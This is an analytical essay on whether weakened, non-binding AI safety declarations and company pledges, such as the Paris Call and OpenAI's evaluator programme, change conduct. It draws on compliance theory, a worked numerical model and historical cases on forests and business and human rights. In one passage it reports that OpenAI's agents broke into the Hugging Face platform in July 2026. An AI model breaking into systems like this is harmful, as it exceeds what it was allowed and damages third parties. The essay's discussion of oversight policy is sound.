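# Whether weakened non-binding principles are worth adopting for AI safety

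## What a weakened non-binding text is and how it can have effects

Governments and AI companies make many of their promises about AI safety in texts that no court can enforce, such as summit declarations, lists of principles, codes of practice and public pledges. Often one party proposes a ban, a deadline or a duty assigned to a named party, and others refuse. A weakened text is one that its parties adopted after removing or softening such wording to reach agreement. Whether such a text is worth having is an open question. It may change what companies and states do, it may change nothing, or it may use up the political will that a binding rule would have needed.

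Hard law means legally binding rules, such as statutes and ratified treaties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, under which providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must test them adversarially or face fines. Soft law means written commitments or principles that set expectations but are not legally binding. An example is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that heads of government and AI executives signed in November 2026.

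Four more terms help in judging either kind of text. Depth is how much a text requires its signatories to change what they would otherwise do. A promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is deep for a company that has never let them in, while a promise to continue existing arrangements has no depth. Participation is how many of the actors that matter have signed, and which ones. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

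Signatories comply with a text if they do what they agreed to do, whatever their reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. If so, OpenAI was complying with the Accord. A text's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If OpenAI would have let the same assessors in anyway, because its security failures that summer had alarmed the public, the Accord had no effect on that decision.

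### How much AI governance is soft law

Soft law dominated AI governance well before today's systems existed. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90 percent of them from the last three of those years. Principles, recommendations and strategies made up 79 percent of the programmes, and voluntary moratoria or bans under 2 percent. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they reported that about 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that figure is generous, because the mechanisms in the companion article, *Soft law 2.0*, include staff training, a budget line and an executive's commitment as well as third-party verification. The count ends three years before the release of ChatGPT.

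By the end of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had reviewed 101 instruments in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). They found 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, 22 percent of them in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have made no binding AI rules themselves. The researchers name nine: France and Germany, where the binding rules come from the EU, and Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland, where no binding law covers general-purpose AI. The tenth appears to be the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

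The researchers chose their sample for variety and warn against generalising from it. They also left out company pledges and non-binding international declarations. Including these would lower the binding share further.

### How drafters weaken a text

The simplest way to weaken a text is to replace "shall", which creates a duty, with "should", which gives advice. A delegation that cannot accept "shall" can often accept "should". Of the 382 provisions in the mapping, 181 are recommendations, and only 32 of those have an enforcement route. Even mandatory wording often lacks legal force, since most of the 94 provisions that Schwab and colleagues coded as "must" requirements are outside hard law. A "must" in a non-binding text is therefore weaker than it looks, but it still makes a broken promise easier to point out.

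Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" keep a commitment in the text but let the signatory decide when it applies. Dropping a deadline has a similar effect, because there is no particular day on which a signatory breaches a duty to report "promptly". Only six of the 27 incident-reporting provisions in the mapping set a specific deadline, such as the 72 hours that a Brazilian resolution gives the courts. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it begins to apply.

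Drafters can also weaken a commitment by changing who makes it. If "Each developer shall report incidents" becomes "we recognise the value of reporting", no particular party has committed to anything. In the Paris Call, for example, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports.

Soft wording alone does not prove that anyone weakened a text. The drafters may have written "should" from the start because nobody asked for more. Proving that a text was weakened requires an earlier draft or an account from someone present during the drafting. Even published versions can differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent tasks, while the Élysée's version adds verification. Comparing the two does not show whether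 someone added that word to one version or removed it from the other.

One clause of the Paris Call shows how much qualifying words matter. In the full text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but this commitment is preceded by "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and followed by "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

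"Support" could mean anything from opening the code base to answering emails. Nobody has the job of deciding who is qualified. "Appropriate" appears twice, and the developer presumably decides what it means each time. The reference to existing practices may matter most because, on a natural reading, a developer can comply by doing only what it already does.

A firmer version, in the author's own wording and taken from no draft or proposal, could run:

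> Each developer shall give at least one independent evaluator access to every model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 30 days before the developer first uses that model internally or releases it. The developer shall have no financial stake in the evaluator and no veto over its staff. The evaluator shall have the same access as an employee who studies the same questions, and shall publish its findings within 60 days of finishing. The developer may withhold only details that would create a security risk, and shall list what it withheld.

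The compute threshold matches the one in California's frontier AI law, and Korea uses the same number as one of three conditions. The standard of access follows METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 METR described the ideal as access comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The 30- and 60-day periods are arbitrary, but they would let an outsider tell from the dates whether a developer had kept its word. It is unclear whether the same ten companies would have signed a text with these terms.

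### How a non-binding text can change conduct

A public promise gives critics a standard for judging conduct. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Researchers immediately compared the two announcements. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

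So critics did use the promise. To show that concern for its reputation changed OpenAI's conduct, we would also need evidence that OpenAI widened the access after the criticism, and either cited the pledge as a reason or behaved differently from a rival that had made no pledge. A spokesperson said that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time, but that is not yet a change in conduct.

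Reputation can also work in the company's favour. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI presented the assessments as meeting the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A company that has made two promises can point to the one it has met, so the weaker text may have shielded OpenAI from criticism over the stronger pledge. The telltale sign of this effect is a company answering complaints about the strong promise by citing the weak one.

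Another route is a shared vocabulary. The evidence for it would be that other bodies later use a term in the same sense and demonstrably took it from the text in question. The OECD's definition of an AI system, which has no legal force of its own, has travelled in this way: the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, uses the OECD formulation. Loss of control over AI systems shows how patchy the process can be. Schwab and colleagues found four formulations of that one risk:

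- Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- New South Wales has limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches in its assessment framework.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice frames the matter as an obligation not to proceed.

No two of these share a threshold or a trigger.

Some texts lead their signatories to set up an institution or a reporting routine. This effect is the easiest to check, because after a year or two it is clear whether the body has staff and publications. The Paris Call signatories agreed to create a public repository of evaluation findings, so observers can check whether it opens and whether developers put anything in it. A new body may still lack the power to act on its findings. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping have a body that evaluates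 AI, but only the EU's AI Office has that power. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit.

A non-binding text can also gain force when someone with power over the outcome cites it, such as a legislator, a judge, a large buyer or a campaigner with public attention. Evidence of this would be a bill, judgment, tender or campaign demand that names the text, and a result that depended on it. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI creates no legal duty, but firms that want to sell to the government must meet the testing requirements in its procurement checklists. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. One expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that industry in Chile at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation of openness about AI, but that chatbots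 on commercial sites there now identify themselves as AI.

The Japanese and Emirati texts had a buyer or a supervisor behind them from the start. A summit declaration has neither, so someone else has to put it to use. Lawmakers seem to cite non-binding texts rarely. In the mapping, 36 of the 101 instruments name another one, and when a reference crosses legal tiers, it is almost always guidance citing a statute. But the researchers recorded references only between instruments in their sample, so they would have missed a statute that cited an international declaration.

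A non-binding text hardens when its content passes into binding law. Similar wording suggests hardening but doesn't prove it, since both texts may have copied a third. A drafting record in which legislators explain where they found a duty is much better evidence. It also matters which part of the content becomes law. The Council of Europe convention put the OECD's definition into a treaty, but on Schwab and colleagues' reading, it gave signatories no obligations aimed at general-purpose models. The philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes soft law that leads step by step towards binding rules from soft law that replaces enforcement, and the two can be hard to tell apart in their first years.

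### Why compliance is not effect

When Anthropic signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, it had already been doing what the evaluator clause describes for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The company had also worked with METR on reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. If signatories were scored on the clause, Anthropic would have to get full marks, but its score would not show what the clause had achieved.

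Suppose ten companies promise to admit independent evaluators and nine of them already do. If all ten keep the promise, compliance is 100 percent, but the promise has changed the behavior of at most one company, and of none if the tenth was about to start anyway. The promise could still matter later by making one of the nine more reluctant to stop. The Paris clause is poorly suited even to that, because a commitment to "existing practices" could require less if those practices are cut back.

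A demanding promise that a company only partly keeps may well do more than an undemanding one that everybody honours. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with a total of six days on site. Under the November agreements, a team of six from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months. That is less than Altman pledged, but it is still a large change.

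It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the pledge. Altman made it soon after the Hugging Face attack, in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic, and the White House Accord followed. All of these pushed OpenAI in the same direction within a few months. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would not cleanly isolate the pledge's effect either, since the companies most willing to sign are probably the ones most willing to act as it asks anyway. Better evidence would be minutes, emails or testimony from inside a company showing that its managers had planned one course and took another because of what they had signed.

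## Arguments for and against accepting a weak agreement

Negotiators have to accept or refuse a weak text before anyone can observe its effect, so they rely on theory and on what became of earlier agreements. The international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made a much-cited case for soft law in 2000. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarise it in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, the case starts from the difficulty of reaching any agreement. States bargain long and hard over a treaty because it will bind them, and less over a text that no court will apply. Abbott and Snidal expected states to choose soft law when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home would be difficult, the subject is politically charged, or some parties stand to gain much more than others. International talks on AI safety tend to have all five problems.

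Soft law is also easier to revise. Suppose a treaty covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers then found a way to reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation. The new models would fall outside the treaty until its members had agreed on an amendment and ratified it. The signatories of a declaration could lower the threshold at their next meeting, though they could also raise it just as easily.

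The remaining argument is that signatories can strengthen a weak text later. Abbott and Snidal wrote that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization", though they thought soft law was often preferable in its own right. A company that has filed voluntary incident reports for two years knows how much work reporting takes, and may object less when a legislature makes it compulsory. But states can also start with a binding framework that contains little and add detail over time, or a few states can make a demanding agreement and admit others later.

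If a strict AI agreement starts with only a few committed states, investment and researchers can move to countries outside it. A wide agreement leaves fewer such countries, and a government that helped write the first version may find it awkward to reject a stricter second one. However, wide participation also means that the most reluctant signatory limits what everyone promises.

A delegation that fails to secure a binding agreement can still insist on a deadline or an outside monitor. Abbott and Snidal rated agreements on whether they bind, how precise they are, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. They therefore used "soft law" more broadly than the many lawyers who reserve it for non-binding texts. Guzman (2003) likewise treats treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate choices, each of which increases what a state loses by breaking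 the agreement.

### What high compliance can hide

Some defenders of soft law go further and claim that states will cooperate more deeply when they need not worry about enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued nearly the reverse, that deeper agreements need more enforcement.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" responds to a group of scholars it calls the managerial school. These scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties even though violations are rarely punished, and they concluded that enforcement matters little. They thought states usually break treaties because of vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or an economic shock, and that the remedy is help rather than punishment.

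Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

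States seldom spend years negotiating a promise that they expect to break. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Perfect compliance with such terms would provide very little evidence of how states behave when a promise is hard to keep.

A simple model of tariff cuts shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both would gain from a mutual cut, but each would gain more, for a while, by cheating while the other complied. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the reward for cheating rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. With the payoffs Downs and colleagues assumed, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent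 retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Different payoffs would give different figures, but the pattern holds wherever the reward for cheating rises faster than the benefit of the agreement.

Soft law may permit more ambition, since states may well write bolder promises when nobody will enforce them. But they may then fail to keep those promises, so a negotiator who gives up all enforcement in exchange for ambitious wording may gain less than she thinks.

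The parties to the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues called the plan an embarrassing failure. It clearly did not solve the problem, but rising pollution alone does not show that the parties would have signed a stricter agreement, or that the sea would have been cleaner without the plan.

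The other case concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, negotiators changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues rightly read this as evidence for enforcement. But the same maritime body ran both the failed rule and the successful one, so the case also gives some support to starting with a poor agreement and improving it. It is unclear whether the first 24 years helped the negotiators in 1978.

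The paper finds nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves and objects only to treating them as a model for harder problems. It also concedes that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If the cost of a safety measure is likely to fall, a shallow agreement might reasonably keep the parties cooperating until it does.

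The managerial view and the enforcement view probably suit different AI promises. Letting an evaluator inspect a model takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks. A developer that breaks such a promise may lack a secure way to give access, which technical help could fix. A company that delays a release while a rival goes ahead could lose its market, so its incentive to cheat looks much more like the one in the tariff model.

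Downs and colleagues also suggested restricting membership to states that would rarely need to break the rules, so that those states could agree to more. They observed that deep agreements often have few members and that large ones tend to be shallow. They said they did not know whether states must choose between depth and breadth.

### Normative inflation

Downs and colleagues' view implies that a shallow text may achieve little. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), Floridi argues that such texts can do damage. He compares declarations to money, which buys less per note when a central bank issues more of it without any growth in output. Similarly, when governments issue more declarations without any growth in enforcement, each one has less influence on what people expect and do. He thinks the first declaration on a subject may matter a good deal, but by the tenth or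 twentieth the added influence is slight and may be negative.

Floridi changes the fable of the boy who cried wolf so that the wolf is there every time, and the villagers stop coming because they have learned that nobody will do anything about it. He draws on research showing that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows. That research covers things like tornado warnings, though, so applying it to summit declarations is an analogy.

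His more direct argument is that weak texts displace strong ones. Campaigners and experts spend their limited time drafting principles. Ministers can then answer demands for a law by pointing to the declaration. The public sees so much activity and assumes that somebody is in charge. Sometimes the displacement is deliberate. Floridi thinks that powerful companies and states encourage weak texts to prevent binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack found that states use soft law to undermine hard law, particularly when powerful states disagree about who should gain. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

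Floridi's complaint is about soft law that replaces enforcement, which he calls substitutive, and not about the kind that leads to binding rules, which he calls iterative. His example of the iterative kind is European data protection, where decades of non-binding frameworks preceded the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). To tell the two apart while a text is still in draft, he proposes four indicators:

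- The text has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date, or a mechanism for reviewing it.
- It describes itself as preparation for a binding text and gives a specific timetable.
- It gives particular duties to actors whom a reader can identify.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting, however slight.

A text with none of the four features is "almost certainly substitutive", but even one with all four may lead to nothing further if governments lose interest. Floridi considers most prominent international AI texts substitutive, with a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles.

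That exception is hard to reconcile with his description of the indicators as necessary. He classes the OECD principles as arguably iterative because they had a peer-review process and because EU legislators referred to them while making the AI Act. Peer review is a form of monitoring, but the legislators' later references are not a timetable, and nobody could have found them in the draft. So the indicators work better if a serious text is expected to meet at least one of them than if it must meet all four.

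The list is still useful to a negotiator because its items are often easier to obtain than binding force. A government that refuses a treaty may agree to meet again in eighteen months and report on what it has done.

Floridi says that evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. European data protection looks like such evidence, but he replies that it had a dominant regulator, a specific trigger and a well-defined subject, and that international AI governance mostly lacks all three. Broader evidence would be hard to interpret, since public alarm produces both declarations and laws. A country with many of each might have passed the laws because of the declarations, despite them, or for unrelated reasons.

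His own account of the technology industry gives some evidence against the displacement argument. He writes that between 2004 and 2019 companies produced codes of conduct and ethics boards that changed nothing at the top, and he regrets having advised or joined the initiatives he names. Binding law then followed anyway: the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. By this account, empty promises did not prevent binding rules, and their visible failure may have strengthened the case for such rules. The promises may still have delayed the rules, which matters when the technology changes in months.

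Critics of Floridi can also point out that unenforced principles give campaigners and litigants something to cite. He grants that this leverage is real but denies that it amounts to governance. His position is less absolute than his title suggests, since he favours narrow agreements where rival powers share an interest, as they might in preventing an AI catastrophe. He argues that "partial gravity is better than none", using "gravity" to mean the power of institutions to command compliance.

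His paper does not estimate the size of the effect. A negotiator's decision depends heavily on whether a weak text would slightly lower the chance of a strong one or eliminate it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are made up. Let the benefit of a text be the fraction of total risk that it removes:

> benefit = share of the risk covered × risk reduction × compliance

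The share covered is the fraction of the total risk that comes from the signatories' own activities. The risk reduction is how much a signatory would cut its risk by keeping every promise, compared with the risk it would have created without the agreement. Compliance is the fraction of that reduction that signatories deliver.

Suppose a strong agreement would cover 40 percent of the risk, cut that share by 30 percent where followed, and achieve 80 percent compliance. It would reduce total risk by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096, or 9.6 percent. A weak agreement that covered 90 percent of the risk, cut that share by 5 percent where followed, and achieved 60 percent compliance would reduce total risk by 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. The strong agreement would reduce risk by about three and a half times as much, despite covering less than half as much of it.

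The negotiator can have the weak text now but might never get the strong one. Suppose the strong text has a 50 percent chance of being adopted if she refuses the weak text and a 30 percent chance if she accepts it. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.096 = 0.048. If the benefits of the two texts add, accepting is worth 0.027 + 0.3 × 0.096, or about 0.056, so she should accept. If accepting cut the chance of the strong text to 10 percent, it would be worth about 0.037, and she should refuse.

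The weak text is worth adopting unless it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than about 28 percentage points, which is the weak text's benefit divided by the strong one's (0.027/0.096). If the strong text had less than a 28 percent chance to begin with, the weak text is worth adopting even if it eliminates that chance.

If the signatories were already going to do most of what the weak text requires, its benefit might be only 0.005. The break-even point would then fall to 0.005/0.096, about 5 percentage points, and a modest loss of political momentum would be enough to make the text a mistake. The arguments of Downs and Floridi combine here, because the shallower a text is, the less displacement it takes to outweigh its benefit.

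If Abbott and Snidal are right that soft law can lead to hard law, a weak text could make a strong one more likely instead of less. If it raises the chance of a strong text worth 0.096 by 10 percentage points, it adds 0.1 × 0.096, or about 0.01, to its own benefit. For a weak text worth 0.005 on its own, about two-thirds of the total value would then come from the higher chance of a strong one. A negotiator in that position should care more about the review clause than about the promises.

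The simple version assumes that the benefits of the two texts add, which favors the weak text. If the strong text would make the weak one redundant, the weak text helps only when the strong one fails. With a 50 percent starting chance, the break-even point then drops from 28 points to about 20. The true figure is probably between the two, because the weak text covers some developers that the strong one misses.

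Delaying the strong text can matter as much as failing to get it. If the benefits are yearly and the strong text is certain to come eventually, the weak text contributes 10 × 0.027 = 0.27 over ten years, while each year's delay to the strong text loses 0.096. The weak text is therefore not worth adopting if it delays the strong one by more than about 2.8 years.

The three factors also depend on one another, which makes the tariff model relevant again. Suppose the drafters kept the strong text's duties but removed its enforcement, and compliance fell from 80 percent to 20. Its benefit would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, slightly less than that of the weak text, even though its duties are stronger.

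### Who is deciding, and what happens if they refuse

The calculation so far applies to a negotiator whose refusal would block the agreement, as it would under a consensus rule, where any one participant can block a decision. If she refuses, the result may be no agreement, another round of talks, or a stricter agreement among fewer states. The same draft can be better than no agreement but worse than the stricter one. She therefore needs an honest estimate of what would follow a refusal, and negotiators who have spent two years on a draft are not well placed to make one.

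Knowing who supports the compromise can help in deciding whether to accept it. If the people who proposed the strong text now favour the weak one, they probably think the strong text cannot be adopted. If opponents of the strong text are the keenest supporters of the compromise, they may expect it to end the discussion. Neither is proof, since opponents may also just want to reach an agreement.

An outsider, such as a company invited to sign a finished declaration, has a different choice. The text will exist whether or not the company signs, so its decision doesn't affect most of the 0.027. Suppose the company accounts for 5 percent of the total risk and would otherwise behave like the average signatory. Its signature is then worth 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0015, and it should stay out if signing would lower the chance of the strong text by more than about 1.6 points. One signature will usually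 do less harm than the whole text, but a famous company's signature might lower the chance by that much.

In practice, outsiders often sign because, as Floridi notes, taking part is free and refusing puts a company's reputation at risk. Such a signature reveals little about what the company intends. Declining does not have to mean doing less, since a company that finds the text too weak can publish a stricter promise of its own. It can also sign and say publicly what is missing.

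A campaigner who considers endorsing the text controls no share of the risk, so her endorsement can matter only by changing how well signatories comply or the chance of something stronger. If her support raised compliance with the weak text from 60 to 62 percent, it would be worth 0.0009, and a drop of one percentage point in the chance of the strong text would cancel that gain. She also has a better fallback than the negotiator, because she can hold signatories to a text she never endorsed, just as the researchers who criticised OpenAI's evaluator programme used Altman's pledge against the company without having praised it first. If she endorses the text, she loses some of her freedom to call it inadequate and gives ministers a respected name to quote when someone asks for a law.

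Floridi argues that experts who help with the drafting have a duty to watch whether the process is making progress and to withdraw if it isn't. An expert who finds none of the four indicators in a text after several drafts has grounds to leave, but she may also be the person pressing hardest for a review date or a reporting duty. Threatening to leave could win her one of those clauses if her departure would make the news. If the organisers would quickly replace her with someone more agreeable, she may do more good by staying and keeping her name off the result.

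## How weakened texts outside AI have fared

Older compromises offer some evidence on whether a weak text leads to a stronger one. In 1992, governments that could not agree on a forest treaty adopted a non-binding statement instead, and no treaty has followed. In 2011, the UN endorsed non-binding principles on business and human rights after a stricter draft had failed, and France, Germany and the EU have since written the core of those principles into law.

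### The Forest Principles

Ola Ullsten, a former Swedish prime minister, reviewed the voluntary Tropical Forests Action Plan and found that it had done little to stop forest destruction. According to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention* (1992), he concluded that an enforceable international law would work better. US President George H. W. Bush took up the idea, and the 1990 Group of Seven summit in Houston then called for a forest treaty by 1992, the year of the UN's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

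Malaysia and India led the opposition. They saw the treaty as an attack on their sovereignty and, because forests absorb carbon, as a way for rich countries to avoid cutting their own emissions. Bush had just refused to commit to carbon cuts. In March 1991 the developing countries agreed to oppose the treaty jointly, and the committee preparing for Rio settled for a non-binding statement of principles. Many developing countries distrusted even this, because donors might later make aid and trade depend on it.

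Supporters tried to keep a treaty possible. In April 1992 the Swedish chair, Bo Kjellén, added a paragraph on forests to Agenda 21, the summit's action plan, which included the option to "negotiate an appropriate legal instrument". India Environment Portal's *The offending paragraph.... and how it got modified* (1992) records that those words reached Rio in square brackets, which negotiators put around wording they have not agreed on. The statement of principles arrived with 73 pairs of brackets, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks.

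Officials argued in Rio for a week without reaching agreement. Klaus Töpfer, the German environment minister, then took over, and at ten in the evening on 11 June he put a package to representatives of 18 countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Finland and the Netherlands supported a treaty. India, Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and Gabon objected, with support from China. The Indonesian minister, Emil Salim, eventually convinced the other side that anything resembling a treaty was unacceptable, and the representatives agreed at three in the morning.

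The original preamble had a paragraph on a possible future legal instrument, but the adopted version commits governments to keep the principles "under assessment for their adequacy with regard to further international cooperation". Another clause asks countries to take agreed methods of forest management into account "as appropriate and if applicable", and only when they write their own national guidelines. The ministers also deleted a paragraph on trade in sustainably managed forest products. One change that didn't weaken the text was its first mention of the importance of forests to local communities, added at India's insistence.

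Malaysia's ambassador, Ting Wen Lian, said that the opponents had given the other side only "a chink", not a window, for later treaty talks. The *International Herald Tribune* reported the day after the summit that the accord enabled the UN to start negotiating a treaty, but the ambassador's assessment proved more accurate.

It is hard to say how much was lost in the compromise, because nobody had agreed on a draft treaty and the Western governments' proposals differed. By the time ministers met in Rio, the stronger alternative was only a promise to negotiate. A treaty that needed the consent of the same 18 countries might have required as little as the principles did.

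Governments kept negotiating through a UN panel on forests from 1995 to 1997 and a successor from 1997 to 2000, which together produced about 270 proposals for action. In 2000 they set up a permanent body, the UN Forum on Forests, and agreed to consider within five years whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework. At the end of that period, the Forum's 2005 session closed without a negotiated outcome, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Delegates provisionally agreed on four global goals, such as reversing the loss of forest cover, and on discussing a voluntary text later. The UN General Assembly adopted that text in December 2007, fifteen years after governments agreed on the earlier non-binding forest text at Rio.

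Countries also did little about the proposals. By 2004 most had not decided whether to carry them out, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. Before Rio, Bush had called for the world to double its forest aid to $2.7 billion, but aid for sustainable forestry fell.

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov thinks governments meant the Forum to be weak. In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), he called it "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". He argues that states created it instead of ending the failed talks because of a norm that governments should deal with environmental problems together. Under that norm, abandoning talks looks worse than founding a forum that cannot decide anything. In an interview for the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he added that states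 then use the empty institution as an excuse to do nothing more. Floridi makes the same complaint about declarations.

Dimitrov's claim about the design is well supported, since governments chose the Forum's mandate and could have given it more power. It is much harder to show that the Forum prevented a treaty. Malaysia had come to support a treaty by the late 1990s, but India, Brazil and other countries remained opposed. Canada, which wanted one, accepted the Forum because it could get nothing better. Sincere disagreement can produce a hollow body as easily as a plan to deceive the public can. Proving that the Forum displaced a treaty would require evidence that a government or campaign gave up on one because the Forum existed.

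Defenders of the forest talks reply that the talks spread national forest programmes, in which a country sets its own forest policy after consulting the people affected. Kjellén's paragraph had already mentioned such programmes alongside the treaty option. By 2010, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated that the programmes covered about three-quarters of the world's forests. This is a real change in how governments work, and it shows that many of them took part. But it is weak evidence of how much they changed their treatment of forests, because a government can write a programme and leave logging as it was. The talks were also not the only cause, since the older Tropical Forests Action Plan had already asked countries for national plans.

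The evidence from deforestation rates is ambiguous. FAO estimates that deforestation fell from about 16 million hectares a year in the 1990s to about 10 million in the late 2010s, but much of that fall came after Brazil began enforcing its own forest law more strictly in 2004. An expert assessment by IUFRO, the international union of forest research organisations, credited the international bodies with raising awareness and adopting programmes, but still reported "an undeniable sense that the regime as a whole is failing".

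### The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

In August 2003 a UN body of independent experts, the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, approved draft Norms for transnational corporations. The Norms used the mandatory "shall" and would have required companies to promote, respect and protect human rights within their "sphere of influence", accept outside monitoring and compensate victims. Amnesty International supported them, and the International Chamber of Commerce fought them. In 2004 the governments on the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that they had not requested the document and that it had no legal standing.

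A year later the Commission asked for a special representative to revisit the subject, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan chose John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard. Ruggie rejected the Norms in his first report, in 2006, objecting that they claimed to restate existing law when international law placed very few duties directly on companies. They also gave companies much the same duties as states without clearly separating the two. For example, a mining company with some influence over a government might have been held responsible for what that government's police did.

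Ruggie did not want to go straight to a treaty either, because he expected negotiations to take many years and doubted that anyone would enforce the result. He also warned that treaty talks could undermine more modest measures that were available sooner. This reverses Floridi's displacement argument, because pursuing the strong text could displace the weak one.

Ruggie spent six years consulting governments, companies and campaigners. His final text has 31 principles. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Legislators later copied the part on human rights due diligence, which means that a company should find out what harm its business causes or contributes to, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report the results. The Human Rights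 Council endorsed the principles unanimously in June 2011. Human Rights Watch complained that the Council had endorsed the status quo, in which governments encourage companies to respect human rights but don't oblige them to.

Governments began to give Ruggie's work more force almost at once. By May 2011 the OECD had added a chapter based on it to its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines do not bind companies, but every government that adheres to them must run an office that hears complaints. In 2017 France required companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for their operations and suppliers. French judges can enforce this duty, and in 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan after a trade union sued.

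Germany tried a voluntary approach first. Its 2016 action plan for the Guiding Principles said the government would consider a law unless at least half of all companies with more than 500 employees had due diligence in place by 2020. A government survey in 2020 found that between 13 and 17 percent of companies met the standard, and parliament passed a supply chain law the following year. Of the episodes in this history, this one comes closest to what Floridi means by iterative soft law, because the plan included a deadline, a measurable target and a warning of what would happen if companies missed it.

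The EU followed in 2024 with a directive that cites the Guiding Principles in its preamble and covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Within a year, the EU started to cut the directive back after companies and several governments complained about cost and competitiveness. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop the EU-wide rules on civil liability and postpone application to 2029. The largest companies will still have a binding duty. But because a law can be weakened soon after it passes, a text's success in hardening into law is better judged a few years later.

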